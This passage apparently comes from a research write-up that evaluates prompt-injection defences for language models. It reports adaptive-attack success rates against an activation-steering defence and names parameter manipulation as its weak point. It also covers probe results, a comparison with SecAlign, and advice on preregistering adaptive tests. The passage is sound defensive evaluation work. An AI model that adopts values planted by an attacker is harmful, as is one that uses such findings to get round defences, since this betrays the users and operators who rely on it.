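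The defence only partly stops parameter manipulation. With 24 attempts per case, the attacker succeeded in 13 of 18 cases, compared with all 18 without the defence. The defence reduced the success rate of single attempts from 70.8 to 30.3 per cent. In the held-out tests of the same model, this type of attack succeeded against the defence only 4.5 and 13.5 per cent of the time. The weak point was already visible in those tests, where parameter manipulation accounted for 10 of the 11 attacks that still succeeded. But their results were a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

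The vector may act in the wrong place for these attacks. A classifier using the activations on the planted text could barely predict whether the model would adopt the attacker's value, with an AUROC of 0.53. The AUROC rose to between 0.82 and 0.90 once the model was writing the value, but steering at that stage did not help significantly. The same search succeeded in only 1 of 18 cases against SecAlign, a defence that retrains the model's weights, although SecAlign's training had included the same kinds of attack wording.

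A failed attack is good evidence of robustness only if the attacker had a fair chance of succeeding. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist prompt injection, tried an adaptive attack, but the attack never received a useful signal to learn from. The paper therefore limits its claim to fixed attacks and does not count the adaptive attack's failure as evidence of robustness. Russinovich likewise treats several failed attacks on Qwen3-30B as inconclusive.

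A developer can preregister an adaptive test by fixing the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the measure of success, as Russinovich did for AutoDojo. Any report of the resulting rate should state those conditions, because an attacker with more attempts or better information may succeed more often.
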